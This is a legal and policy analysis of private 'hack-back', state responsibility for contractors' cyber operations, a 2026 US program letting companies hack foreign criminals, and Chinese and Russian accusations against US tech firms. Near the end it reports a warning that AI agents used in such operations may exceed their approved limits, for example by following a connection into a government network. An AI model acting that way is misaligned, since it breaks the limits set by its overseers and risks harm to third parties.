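When the German Marshall Fund published *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, 79 states and 688 companies had signed the Paris Call, but China and Russia had not. The first Trump administration also refused to sign, because those two countries were absent, according to ZDNet's *VP Harris announces US support for international cybersecurity partnership in Paris*. Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support on November 10, 2021. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) described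 this as support for a "voluntary commitment" that the United States would interpret consistently with its existing obligations, so Washington accepted no new legal duty.

It is less clear whether the United States still supports the Paris Call. It was on the Paris Call's list of supporters in June 2025. In January 2026 the second Trump administration announced that it was leaving 66 international organizations. Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, named the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the International Law Commission among them, but not the Paris Call. The United States does not appear to have renounced its signature. But it has since created a program in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision, which is more consistent with the wording of the eighth principle than with its purpose.

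The list of Paris Call signatories also included Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook (now Meta), but not OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Amazon. The absence of these four is probably not much evidence of their views on hack-back, since Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2018 and the Call has attracted little attention in recent years. A signature is also weak evidence of restraint, because nobody enforces the principles. Still, two of the developers with the most valuable model weights have not made even this commitment.

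### The UN norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which the UN's members reaffirmed in 2021. Under one norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers. The experts explained in 2021 that a government that learns of such activity should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it, but need not monitor every network in the country.

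The 2015 report's section on international law also includes a statement that states "must not use proxies" to commit internationally wrongful acts. The experts wrote "must" here and "should" in the norms because they considered the proxy rule part of existing law. But both sentences cover only acts that would be wrongful if a state committed them. A government that thinks quiet spying does not break international law can therefore hire a company to spy without, in its own view, violating either sentence.

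Under another of the norms, states should not use emergency response teams, which help cyberattack victims, for malicious activity abroad. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* (2026), by a security specialist who spent eleven years advising governments against such programs, points out that several American companies likely to join the new federal program run or staff these teams for other countries. Foreign teams might stop sharing information with such a company if they feared it would use the information to plan an attack. An AI developer would then find it harder to get a foreign team's help in tracing its weights.

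A state does not break the law just by ignoring a norm, although other states may criticize it. The UN working group that discussed the norms until July 2025 did not add one on private hack-back. When it discussed private actors, it focused mostly on the growing trade in hacking tools and services. In a statement for the group's informal dialogue in December 2023, the Paris Peace Forum (2023) called the ban on private hack-back "particularly relevant" to cyber mercenaries, companies that hack for paying clients.

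The United States and China also used the group's meetings to accuse each other. In February 2025 the Chinese diplomat Wang Lei accused the US government of "long-lasting, systematic and large scale" attacks on China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Wang Lei Exercised Right to Reply in Response to US Remarks*, 2025). Delegations are unlikely to agree on detailed rules for companies while they are disputing what their own governments have done.

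A permanent body called the Global Mechanism has replaced the working group. Its mandate does not mention hack-back by companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) was pessimistic about the new body, partly because the United States had left several of the informal coalitions that had brought ideas and trust into UN negotiations. But the January withdrawals did not include the most consequential bodies that deal with state behavior online, according to The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*, so the United States can still take part.

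### When a private act becomes an act of the state

The binding rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept their rules on attribution as customary law, which binds every state. Leaving the commission does not release the United States from those rules. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations, so a foreign government complaining about a break-in has to show both attribution and breach.

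*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies the articles to hacking. Two of its authors work in China and two in Europe, so it is a useful guide to what lawyers on both sides would accept, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, such as Cyber Command and the NSA, are acts of the state. A private company can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no real freedom to decide how it operates. No commercial AI developer comes close to meeting that test.

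Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Chen and colleagues think a contract can give a company this power, as when a government hires a security firm for national cyber defense. The company must be using the state's authority at the time, not pursuing its own business. Lawyers disagree about which tasks are governmental, but breaking into computers as part of a police investigation is a strong candidate.

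Under Article 8, a private party's conduct counts as the state's if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An official who tells a company to enter a particular server has given an instruction. Direction suggests an ongoing relationship in which the state guides the company without ordering each step.

Control is the most disputed basis for holding a state responsible for private acts. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the rebels' abuses attributable to the United States. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and it had not. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct,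 including arming the rebels.

In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test based on whether a state had "overall control" of an organized armed group, meaning that it supported the group and helped plan its activities in general. The International Court of Justice rejected this as a rule of attribution in 2007. Some lawyers still prefer it for cyber operations because governments can easily keep their distance from the hackers they support. Chen and colleagues think it is premature to call this test the law and note that the tribunal designed it for armed groups, which many hacker groups do not resemble.

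Under the stricter test, an American developer's break-in is not attributable to the United States merely because the developer sells models to the Pentagon, receives government warnings about Chinese hackers and employs former intelligence officers. Funding hackers, giving them tools or tolerating what they do is also not enough for attribution under Article 8.

Under Article 11, a state can still become responsible for private conduct afterwards if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The leading case began in 1979, when militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found that the seizure was not at first an act of Iran, but that the continuing occupation became one after Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to maintain it. Approval alone is not enough, so Hillary Clinton's praise for Google in 2010 did not turn its entry into the Taiwanese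 server into an American act.

The articles do not specify how much evidence a government needs. In Chen and colleagues' report, the Chinese authors argue that an accusing state should generally have to prove its claim, even outside court. The European authors would require a formal burden of proof only in courts and similar proceedings. If China took its own scholars' view, it would have to produce evidence that the United States was behind a company's intrusion. In practice, governments often make such accusations without meeting any legal standard.

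### What a government must prevent, and how it may respond

Even if a break-in counts as a state's act, it may not be unlawful. France said in 2019 that any unauthorized entry by a state into French systems may violate French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty that such an entry would break. The United States also denies that every cyber operation without consent is unlawful. There is broader agreement that destroying data or disabling machines can be unlawful, so deleting stolen weights is legally riskier for a state than reading a server's logs.

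A government may also be responsible for its own failure to stop a private hacker. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". France and the Netherlands consider this duty of due diligence legally binding online. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of state practice to support a general duty. The corresponding UN norm is voluntary.

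If due diligence is a legal duty, a government that knows a gang is keeping a stolen model on its territory must act, and so must the United States if it knows that an American developer is breaking into foreign servers. The United States could cite the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to show that it forbids such break-ins, but that defense would weaken each time prosecutors knew of a case and did nothing. Some scholars would go further and attribute the hack itself to a state that fails in this duty, which existing law does not do.

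Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Only states can take them. They must respond to a wrongful act by the state they target, which a public accusation from a company like Mandiant does not establish. They must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must not involve force. The injured state normally has to demand that the other state stop, and to give notice of what it plans to do, though it may skip the notice in urgent cases.

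A developer therefore cannot defend a hack-back as a countermeasure, however strong its evidence. A government could hire the developer to carry out a countermeasure on the government's behalf, but only in response to a wrongful act by the other state. Such an act would be difficult to establish even if that state's spies stole the weights, because many governments, including the American one, do not consider espionage in itself a violation of international law. If the United States argued that copying a file from a company's server violated its sovereignty, China could use the same argument against the NSA. The United States might do better to rely on a narrower wrong, such as damage the thieves caused while breaking in.

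Governments can also plead necessity, regardless of who is to blame. They must show that breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Such a plea might be justified if terrorists were about to use a model to help them build a biological weapon, but not over a lost commercial lead.

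### The same break-in with and without a government contract

Suppose a criminal gang steals an American developer's model weights and puts them on a rented server in a country whose government had nothing to do with the theft. The developer's engineers break into the server, read its logs and delete the weights. By mistake, they also erase the records of a medical clinic that uses the same server.

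If the developer acted alone, the break-in is not attributable to the United States. The company is not an organ of the state, no law gave it governmental authority and no official told it what to do. Even if an FBI agent had heard of the plan and done nothing to stop it, Article 8 does not cover toleration. The engineers have probably committed crimes in both countries, and the clinic may be able to sue. The other government can prosecute the engineers if it can arrest them, or ask Washington to prosecute them. It cannot lawfully take countermeasures against the United States for the break-in itself. Its best claim would be that the United States failed to exercise due diligence, but Washington would deny that it had any such legal duty.

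The president could still change this by announcing that the United States had taken its model back and accepted responsibility for the operation. Article 11 would then probably make the deletion an American act from the beginning. He might make the announcement simply to share the credit, without realizing that he was also accepting liability.

If the developer had a contract with the Justice Department and officials had approved the plan in writing, Article 8 would make the break-in an act of the United States, and Article 5 probably would too. The engineers would type the same commands, but they would be following the government's instructions. Under the White House's August memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), companies in the federal program act only "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".

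The other government can now argue that the United States violated its sovereignty by destroying data on its territory. If that is right, the United States must stop and offer compensation for the clinic's records. If it refuses, it may face countermeasures. The United States cannot call its own operation a countermeasure, because the gang's theft was not an act of the other state. It could argue that the other government knowingly sheltered the gang, but that argument would rely on the duty of due diligence, which the United States says has not been established.

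The legal basis matters most if the engineers exceed their orders. Suppose officials had approved only reading the logs, and the engineers deleted the file anyway. If Article 8 applied only because of the government's instructions, the deletion might not be attributable to the United States. It would still be attributable if the government had effective control of the operation, or if Article 5 applied, because a state is responsible for a company using governmental authority even when the company disobeys. American lawyers would therefore prefer to argue that the engineers were contractors who disobeyed instructions, while the other side's lawyers would argue that they were exercising American police powers.

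*The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* concludes that the memorandum's promises of close control answer the charge of vigilantism but also make the operations acts of the United States. It argues that "Washington cannot have both" reassurance and deniability. The paper is right about attribution, though some of the operations might still be lawful. The contract does not protect the engineers from prosecution in countries such as Britain, where a foreign government's approval is no defense.

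The contract has mixed effects on the risk of escalation. It turns a criminal case into a dispute between governments, and the injured government may feel obliged to retaliate. But it also lets that government negotiate with the United States, which can order the company to stop and can pay for the damage. A developer acting alone can do neither on behalf of the United States. The injured government may not be able to tell whether the developer acted under contract or alone, because the contract and the written approval would probably be secret.

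### Japan's alternative

Japan has removed much of that uncertainty by giving the state the power to enter foreign computers. On May 16, 2025, its parliament passed active cyber defense legislation that allows the authorities to reach the source of an attack and neutralize it, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* reports that the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may enter and disable foreign servers that attackers are using. One of the incidents behind the law was a 2023 breach of Japan's national cybersecurity center by suspected Chinese hackers.

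Under Japan's active cyber defense law, the police act first, and the military steps in only in limited cases. Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* reports that an independent panel must authorize monitoring and countermeasures in advance. Companies that run vital infrastructure must report breaches to the government, but they gain no right to pursue the intruders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* projected that the power to enter foreign servers would take effect within a year and a half of the law's passage. The government plans to have the whole system working in 2027.

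Under Article 4, every such operation is an act of Japan. A foreign government that traced one to the Japanese police would not have to guess whether a company had acted alone, and it would know which government to contact. It could still object that Japan had violated its sovereignty, because under international law a Japanese statute cannot authorize entry into another country's computers.

Japan's approach would help an AI developer only in some cases, because the authorities may act when necessary to prevent or limit a serious cyber incident. If a thief used a stolen model to attack Japanese hospitals, the police could probably disable the server running it. If the thief quietly used the model for research, there might be no attack for them to stop, and the developer would have to rely on diplomacy or ordinary criminal law to get its weights back.

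## The August 2026 US memorandum on private cyber operations

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a program in which American companies would break into foreign criminals' computers under contract, with federal officials approving the targets and supervising the work. Japan, by contrast, reserved the power to enter foreign computers for its police and military.

The memorandum builds on Executive Order 14390, which Trump signed on March 6, the day the White House released its cyber strategy. As Lawfare summarized it, the order told federal agencies to coordinate a rapid response to cybercrime, scam centers and other online fraud. The strategy did not authorize companies to hack anyone. Shortly afterwards, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he was not talking about companies "engaged in a cyber offensive campaign", only about companies giving the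 government information and tools. Under the August memorandum, companies were to do the hacking too. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) justified the program partly by the $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

### From a threat report to an operation

If a foreign gang locks an American hospital chain's files for ransom, the chain can make a commercial agreement with a Participating Company, a US company accepted into the program. The chain can give the company information its security staff collected in the normal course of business, such as logs and malware samples. Federal, state and local agencies can also tell Participating Companies about threats. The company must disclose all these agreements to the National Coordination Center, which runs the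 program. Trump created the center in January 2025 to coordinate federal work against transnational criminal organizations.

The company then uses a government template to propose an operation, but it still has no permission to touch the gang's computers. Officials check the proposal against what federal law enforcement, the military, the intelligence agencies, and the State and Treasury departments are already doing, so that the company does not accidentally interfere with one of their operations. They also decide whether the target is eligible and whether the operation would harm other government interests. The detailed rules for both reviews have to follow a classified annex.

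Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review each proposal and must give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The company then carries out the operation on the government's behalf, but it is unclear how closely officials will watch. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, told Defense One that it would be hard to coordinate government decisions and company activity in near real time, and that he did not know of "any analogous precedent."

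If the company discovers it has exceeded the approved limits, it must stop, minimize what it keeps or shares, and notify the center immediately. The memorandum gives the examples of targeting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls. A German clinic on the same server as the gang would have no comparable protection unless the approved plan provided it. The public text does not require anyone to tell the German government. The State Department takes part in the check for conflicts but has no explicit veto, and two officials whose departments mainly enforce the law at home make the final decision.

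Companies must pass a vetting process that covers their technical skill, their record in cyber operations, and the security of their staff and buildings. They sign a contract with one of the two departments, which reviews their participation at least once a year. Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists a bond of at least $1 million among the conditions of entry, but the memorandum allows the departments to demand a bond without requiring them to. A company would forfeit the money for "non-compliance" with its contract. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this term is undefined. The threat of losing $1 million might keep a small security firm compliant, but it would have little effect on a frontier AI developer.

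### What the companies may do

The program covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information. The company may alter or briefly disrupt the system if that is essential to the spying, provided it does not intend to cause physical effects or make the system less usable. In an effects operation, the company manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them. Targets can include industrial control systems and the physical infrastructure they run.

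Surveillance can include collecting information for a later effects operation. A foreign official who discovers a Participating Company mapping a network therefore has good reason to worry that such an operation will follow, even if the company has permission only for surveillance.

The directors may not approve an operation that would have "Critical Outcomes", meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Baker McKenzie and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* both treat this as a complete ban on such operations. But the memorandum only bars the two directors from approving them, and does not specify whether someone more senior could.

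The limit still allows a great deal of damage, because the definition of Critical Outcomes does not mention significant economic harm. According to press reports, the fast approval process in NSPM-13, Trump's 2018 rules for the military, did take account of it. A company could wipe every server a foreign business owned and bankrupt it without injuring anyone, and many lawyers would doubt that this was a use of force.

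### Who counts as a target

Companies may operate only against a "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organization". The definition covers foreign groups of any size that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, an American or American interests. The memorandum does not define cyber-enabled crime. Baker McKenzie counts economic espionage among the common examples, along with ransomware and scams.

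The definition excludes only groups that are institutions of a foreign government or are "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection.

Several commentators have described a much broader exclusion than the one in the text. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says that the memorandum "expressly forbids going after state-associated groups". The headline of Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026) said that state-backed hackers were excluded. A gang that a government funds, protects or sometimes hires is associated with the state and may well have its backing, but the government does not wholly operate it.

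Unit 61398 was part of the Chinese army, so the rule would have protected it. A gang that bribes the local police to leave it alone is clearly an eligible target. The difficult cases are hackers who work partly for a government and partly for themselves, and Russia has many of them. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* gives two examples. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and protecting criminals involved in the breach of Yahoo. One of the criminals also broke into other systems for his own profit. The US Treasury has said that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp gang, worked for the FSB and carried out projects for the Russian state while his gang kept stealing money. On these facts, neither group was wholly under the government's direction, and a Participating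 Company could probably have attacked both.

China's contractors raise the same problem. i-Soon, a private company in Shanghai, employed eight of the 12 Chinese nationals whom American prosecutors charged in March 2025. According to the prosecutors, it broke into some systems at the request of Chinese security agencies and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the agencies the data. A company that chooses some of its own targets is hardly "wholly operated" by its customers. But if a Participating Company wiped i-Soon's servers, it would probably destroy files belonging to the Ministry of State Security, and Beijing would be unlikely to see the operation as action against ordinary crime.

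The rule for targets also applies to a group as a whole, whereas under the international rule on state responsibility, a single hack can be a state's act even if the hackers are otherwise independent. Washington could therefore hold Russia legally responsible for a hack and also send a company after the hackers as a private gang. American lawyers could defend both positions, but Moscow would probably see the distinction as an excuse for attacking people who worked for it.

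If another government, such as Russia's or China's, copied the rule, American Participating Companies would be eligible targets. They break into foreign computers, which is a crime in most countries, and they work for the US government only part of the time.

The presumption makes mistakes more likely, because the less US intelligence agencies know about a group, the easier that group is to target. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) points out that the intelligence needed to show government direction is often hard to collect. Daniel thinks that establishing a group's exact relationship with the Russian government is "often impossible". There is still a practical case for the presumption. CSIS estimates that separating state hackers from criminals could take months, by which time the chance to act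 may have passed. Officials might never approve an operation against Russians if they had to prove that a gang was independent.

But the presumption may be wrong about who is using the computer. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington and supports stronger action against Russian hackers, told Defense One that companies with an incomplete picture are "bound to get it wrong some of the time". CSIS recommends that the government draw up a list of approved targets and share its intelligence on them with the companies. The directors may also reject an eligible target to protect other American interests, including diplomacy. The administration did something similar in 2025, when it briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia during talks on Ukraine.

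Daniel sees a possible advantage in the uncertainty. If an American company hits a Russian gang, Moscow has to "either acknowledge a relationship or let the group take the damage". He adds that this works only if the United States chooses its targets carefully, since an accidental strike on Russian intelligence officers could have much greater consequences. Even with careful targeting, Moscow could instead say nothing and encourage the gangs it protects to attack more American hospitals. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that poorly calibrated operations could escalate the campaigns that hostile states run with criminals.

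### Whether the program is hack-back

Journalists and lawyers disagree about whether to call the program "hack-back". The press typically does, as in Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*. The law firms Wiley and WilmerHale both deny that the memorandum authorizes hack-back, because companies may act only with the government's approval and under its control. WilmerHale prefers to call it a framework for "contractor-supported cyber operations". But another law firm, Cooley, uses the phrase in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), which describes participants responding on behalf of hacking victims.

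Wiley and WilmerHale are right about the law. A company that discovers a theft and breaks into the thief's server still commits the same crime it would have before August. The program also does not give companies a license to use as they see fit, which some of the proposed letters of marque might do.

As the press has reported, victims can prompt an operation by engaging a Participating Company to propose a strike on the people who robbed them. The public text also does not bar a Participating Company from proposing a strike on its own attacker. The directors decide which proposals go ahead, but the companies making them may have clients to satisfy.

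The label "hack-back" could also mislead people abroad, because it suggests a company acting on its own authority and understates the US government's role. A foreign government that took the term literally might open a criminal investigation when it should raise the matter with the State Department.

### Control at home and responsibility abroad

The memorandum does not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* notes that the memorandum does not fully explain how a private business could lead spying or disruptive operations.

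The program's legal basis is probably section 1030(f), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for government agencies. The memorandum places the program within "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", wording that closely follows the statute. In effect, the administration is arguing that a break-in by a supervised contractor is an act of the government. That argument is untested, but it is much stronger than any defense available to a company acting alone, and it gets stronger the more closely officials control the work. This helps explain why the memorandum requires the government's "complete oversight and control" of companies' work.

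The argument also requires the government to have the power to conduct the operation itself. Leonard Bailey, who analyzed the program for the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that the memorandum creates no new authorities. CSIS notes that military or intelligence law normally authorizes offensive cyber operations. Neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security has military authority, though parts of both have intelligence powers, so it is uncertain which law would let either department destroy a server in another country.

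The same emphasis on control makes the United States responsible abroad for what the companies do. In its fact sheet, the White House promises that they will work under the government's "direction, control, and authority". A foreign government would still have to trace an intrusion to the program, but it could then quote the White House to show that the United States was responsible. Officials could weaken that case only by supervising the companies less, which would leave them more exposed to prosecution in the United States.

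A recent British judgment shows that the consequences may include lawsuits. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court considered a claim by Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in Britain. They alleged that Bahrain's agents had infected their computers with spyware from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out in 2014. Bahrain claimed state immunity, which normally prevents one country's courts from hearing cases against another country.

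Britain's State Immunity Act makes an exception to immunity for death, personal injury, and damage to tangible property caused by "an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain argued that its agents had acted in Bahrain. On July 27, 2026, sixteen days before Trump signed the memorandum, the court rejected this by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain wherever the hacker is, just as setting off an explosion there with a remotely controlled drone would be. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that people act where they are, even if the effects are elsewhere. He found no example of a state denying immunity when the agent was abroad, and concluded that the majority had put Britain in breach of international law.

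The judges assumed the activists' allegations were true when they decided on immunity, so the activists still have to prove their case. The ruling matters for the American program because criminals often work through hijacked machines in other countries. If a Participating Company injured someone by mistakenly entering a British computer, the victim could probably sue the United States in an English court. The company could hardly claim more immunity than the government that sent it. Someone who had lost only data might have no such claim against the United States, because the exception to immunity covers tangible property. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) notes that Singapore and Australia modeled their immunity laws on Britain's, so courts there might follow the ruling.

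A court can also rule against a foreign state that refuses to take part, though the plaintiff may not be able to collect the money. According to Lawfare, Saudi Arabia stopped defending a similar spyware case and lost it in 2026.

Other governments could also use the majority's reasoning against Britain and the United States in diplomatic disputes. The judges called the alleged surveillance a "serious and intrusive interference" with British territorial sovereignty, although it destroyed nothing. The court was interpreting a British statute and did not overrule the narrower view of sovereignty that Britain's attorney general took in 2018. Still, a government that caught an American contractor reading files stored on its territory could now quote the highest court of a close American ally.

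### Progress since August

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to establish the program's operating procedures. They do not appear to have published any, and the memorandum does not require them to. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the administration was still preparing the program and filling leadership posts, and had not settled how companies would be paid or what protection they would have. The directors' first status report is due by February 8, 2027, but it goes to two White House officials and may never become public.

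Liability may deter companies from participating. Baker McKenzie notes that the memorandum creates no civil immunity. It also does not specify who is responsible if a company follows an approved plan based on intelligence that turns out to be wrong. Defense One asked Homeland Security about this and got no answer. Wiley advises companies to negotiate indemnification, keep records of every approval, and find out beforehand whether the government would invoke the state secrets privilege to protect them in court. CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for the first year and then review it.

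Companies also risk retaliation. Christopher Painter, the former State Department official, warned that they could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became public, and a secrecy clause in an American contract would not stop Russia from exposing them. CSIS adds that the administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organizations, and that cartels could physically attack a company's employees.

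Given these risks, Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at companies able to operate at scale will sign up. If he is right, the program may have to rely on smaller firms, which have less to lose and are explicitly welcome under the memorandum. These firms might be quick and skilled, but they would be less able to compensate victims of a mistake or withstand state retaliation.

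Published accounts of the program include little about foreign governments' reactions. Defense One contacted the Russian embassy in Washington but did not report a reply. Moscow and Beijing may be waiting for an operation before they object, so silence before any visible operation is poor evidence that they would tolerate the program.

No AI company has been publicly identified as a participant. A frontier developer might have trouble qualifying, because companies need "proven performance of cyber operations" and most developers' experience is in defending their own networks. A developer could more easily become a client of a Participating Company and supply it with threat information.

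AI models could also be used as tools in the program. The memorandum directs the National Coordination Center to automate parts of the program where appropriate, and Participating Companies may want AI agents to do some of the hacking. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that such agents are more likely to exceed the limits of an approved operation, and that a company could forfeit its bond or face a lawsuit "at machine speed". For example, the two directors might approve a search of one server and learn only afterwards that an agent had followed a connection into a government network.

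## How Russia and China tie US technology companies to Washington

The White House openly says that companies in the August 2026 program will break into foreign computers on the US government's behalf. Russia and China had accused American technology companies of serving Washington well before the program. They usually based this accusation on what a company's products could do, or on what American law might one day require of it. If an American AI developer broke into a network in either country, officials there would already have an explanation, which is that the company was working for Washington.

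### Apple and the NSA

On June 1, 2023, Russia's FSB security service said it had uncovered an American intelligence operation that used iPhones. Its statement, reported in Interfax's *Russia's FSB says it uncovered U.S. security services' operation involving Apple devices*, said malware had infected several thousand phones, including some registered to the embassies of NATO countries, Israel and China. The FSB said the malware exploited "software vulnerabilities set by the manufacturer" and took this as proof that Apple worked closely with the NSA. It also said Apple helped American agencies control "any persons of interest to the White House".

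Apple replied that it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product", according to CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation*. The NSA declined to comment.

Someone had in fact hacked iPhones in Russia. On the same day, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding spyware on several dozen of its own employees' phones. A malicious iMessage attachment installed the spyware without any action by the user, and the spyware then sent out microphone recordings, photos and locations. Kaspersky did not name a culprit. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023) reports that Kaspersky first said it could not tell whether the FSB had described the same spyware, but an hour later pointed to a statement by Russia's computer security agency that the technical traces matched.

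The hackers used at least four exploits and a flaw in Apple's chips, all previously unknown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023). Few organizations could do that, and the NSA is a reasonable suspect. But *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies* reported that the FSB provided no evidence that Apple had cooperated. Intelligence agencies look for phone flaws on their own, and a company that advertises privacy has a strong reason not to help them.

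Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber policy expert, calls such accusations "quasi-attribution" because they are somewhat specific but lack technical detail. He told CyberScoop that the FSB was under no real pressure to publish more, since a belief in Apple's involvement was enough to justify restrictions on iPhones. The Russian government had already barred some officials from using iPhones in March 2023, out of concern that Western intelligence agencies could get into them. That concern was probably sincere, because the government acted on it months before it accused anyone in public. It does not show that the FSB thought Apple was an accomplice, since a phone that the NSA can hack is dangerous to a Kremlin official whether or not the manufacturer helped.

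### Nvidia's H20 chips

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

In its announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts who said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not describe any test of an H20. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, would have required advanced chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling,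 but it had not progressed since its introduction in May. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

If the H20 already had such functions, Congress would have had less reason to demand them. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, had said "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, and a Chinese regulator could quote him without distorting his meaning much.

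Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors, and it also opposed the American proposals. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1990s NSA project meant to provide strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia's arguments were technically sound, but they could not fully answer Beijing, because Nvidia would have to comply with the bill if Congress passed it.

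The lawmakers saw a location check as protection against smuggling, but the Chinese regulator saw it as a way for Americans to find Chinese computers and perhaps turn them off. A beacon that a developer hid alongside model weights as an anti-theft device would raise the same problem. If Chinese investigators found it transmitting from a data center, they would have evidence of an American company's tracking code on a Chinese machine, whereas the regulator presented no such evidence against Nvidia.

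China's worry about the chips was probably partly real. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, and suggested that people in key confidential positions could use domestic ones. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in the following weeks officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. This advice worked against China's AI developers, who wanted better hardware.

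The advice also helped Chinese chipmakers. Geopolitechs notes that suspicion of the H20 rose sharply after American officials said publicly that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Even without fearing backdoors, the Chinese government would have had a commercial reason to give the same advice. It had already restricted purchases from an American chipmaker in 2023, when the memory chip maker Micron failed a Chinese cybersecurity review within two months and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it.

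### The order to drop foreign security software

In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The authorities were concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters could not establish how many companies received the notice.

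Bloomberg saw the directive, and Lee (2026) reported in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* that companies had until the middle of the year to switch to domestic products. The directive accused the foreign firms of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence. A separate notice from a securities regulator, dated December 19, described Palo Alto Networks as having "a US-Western intelligence background".

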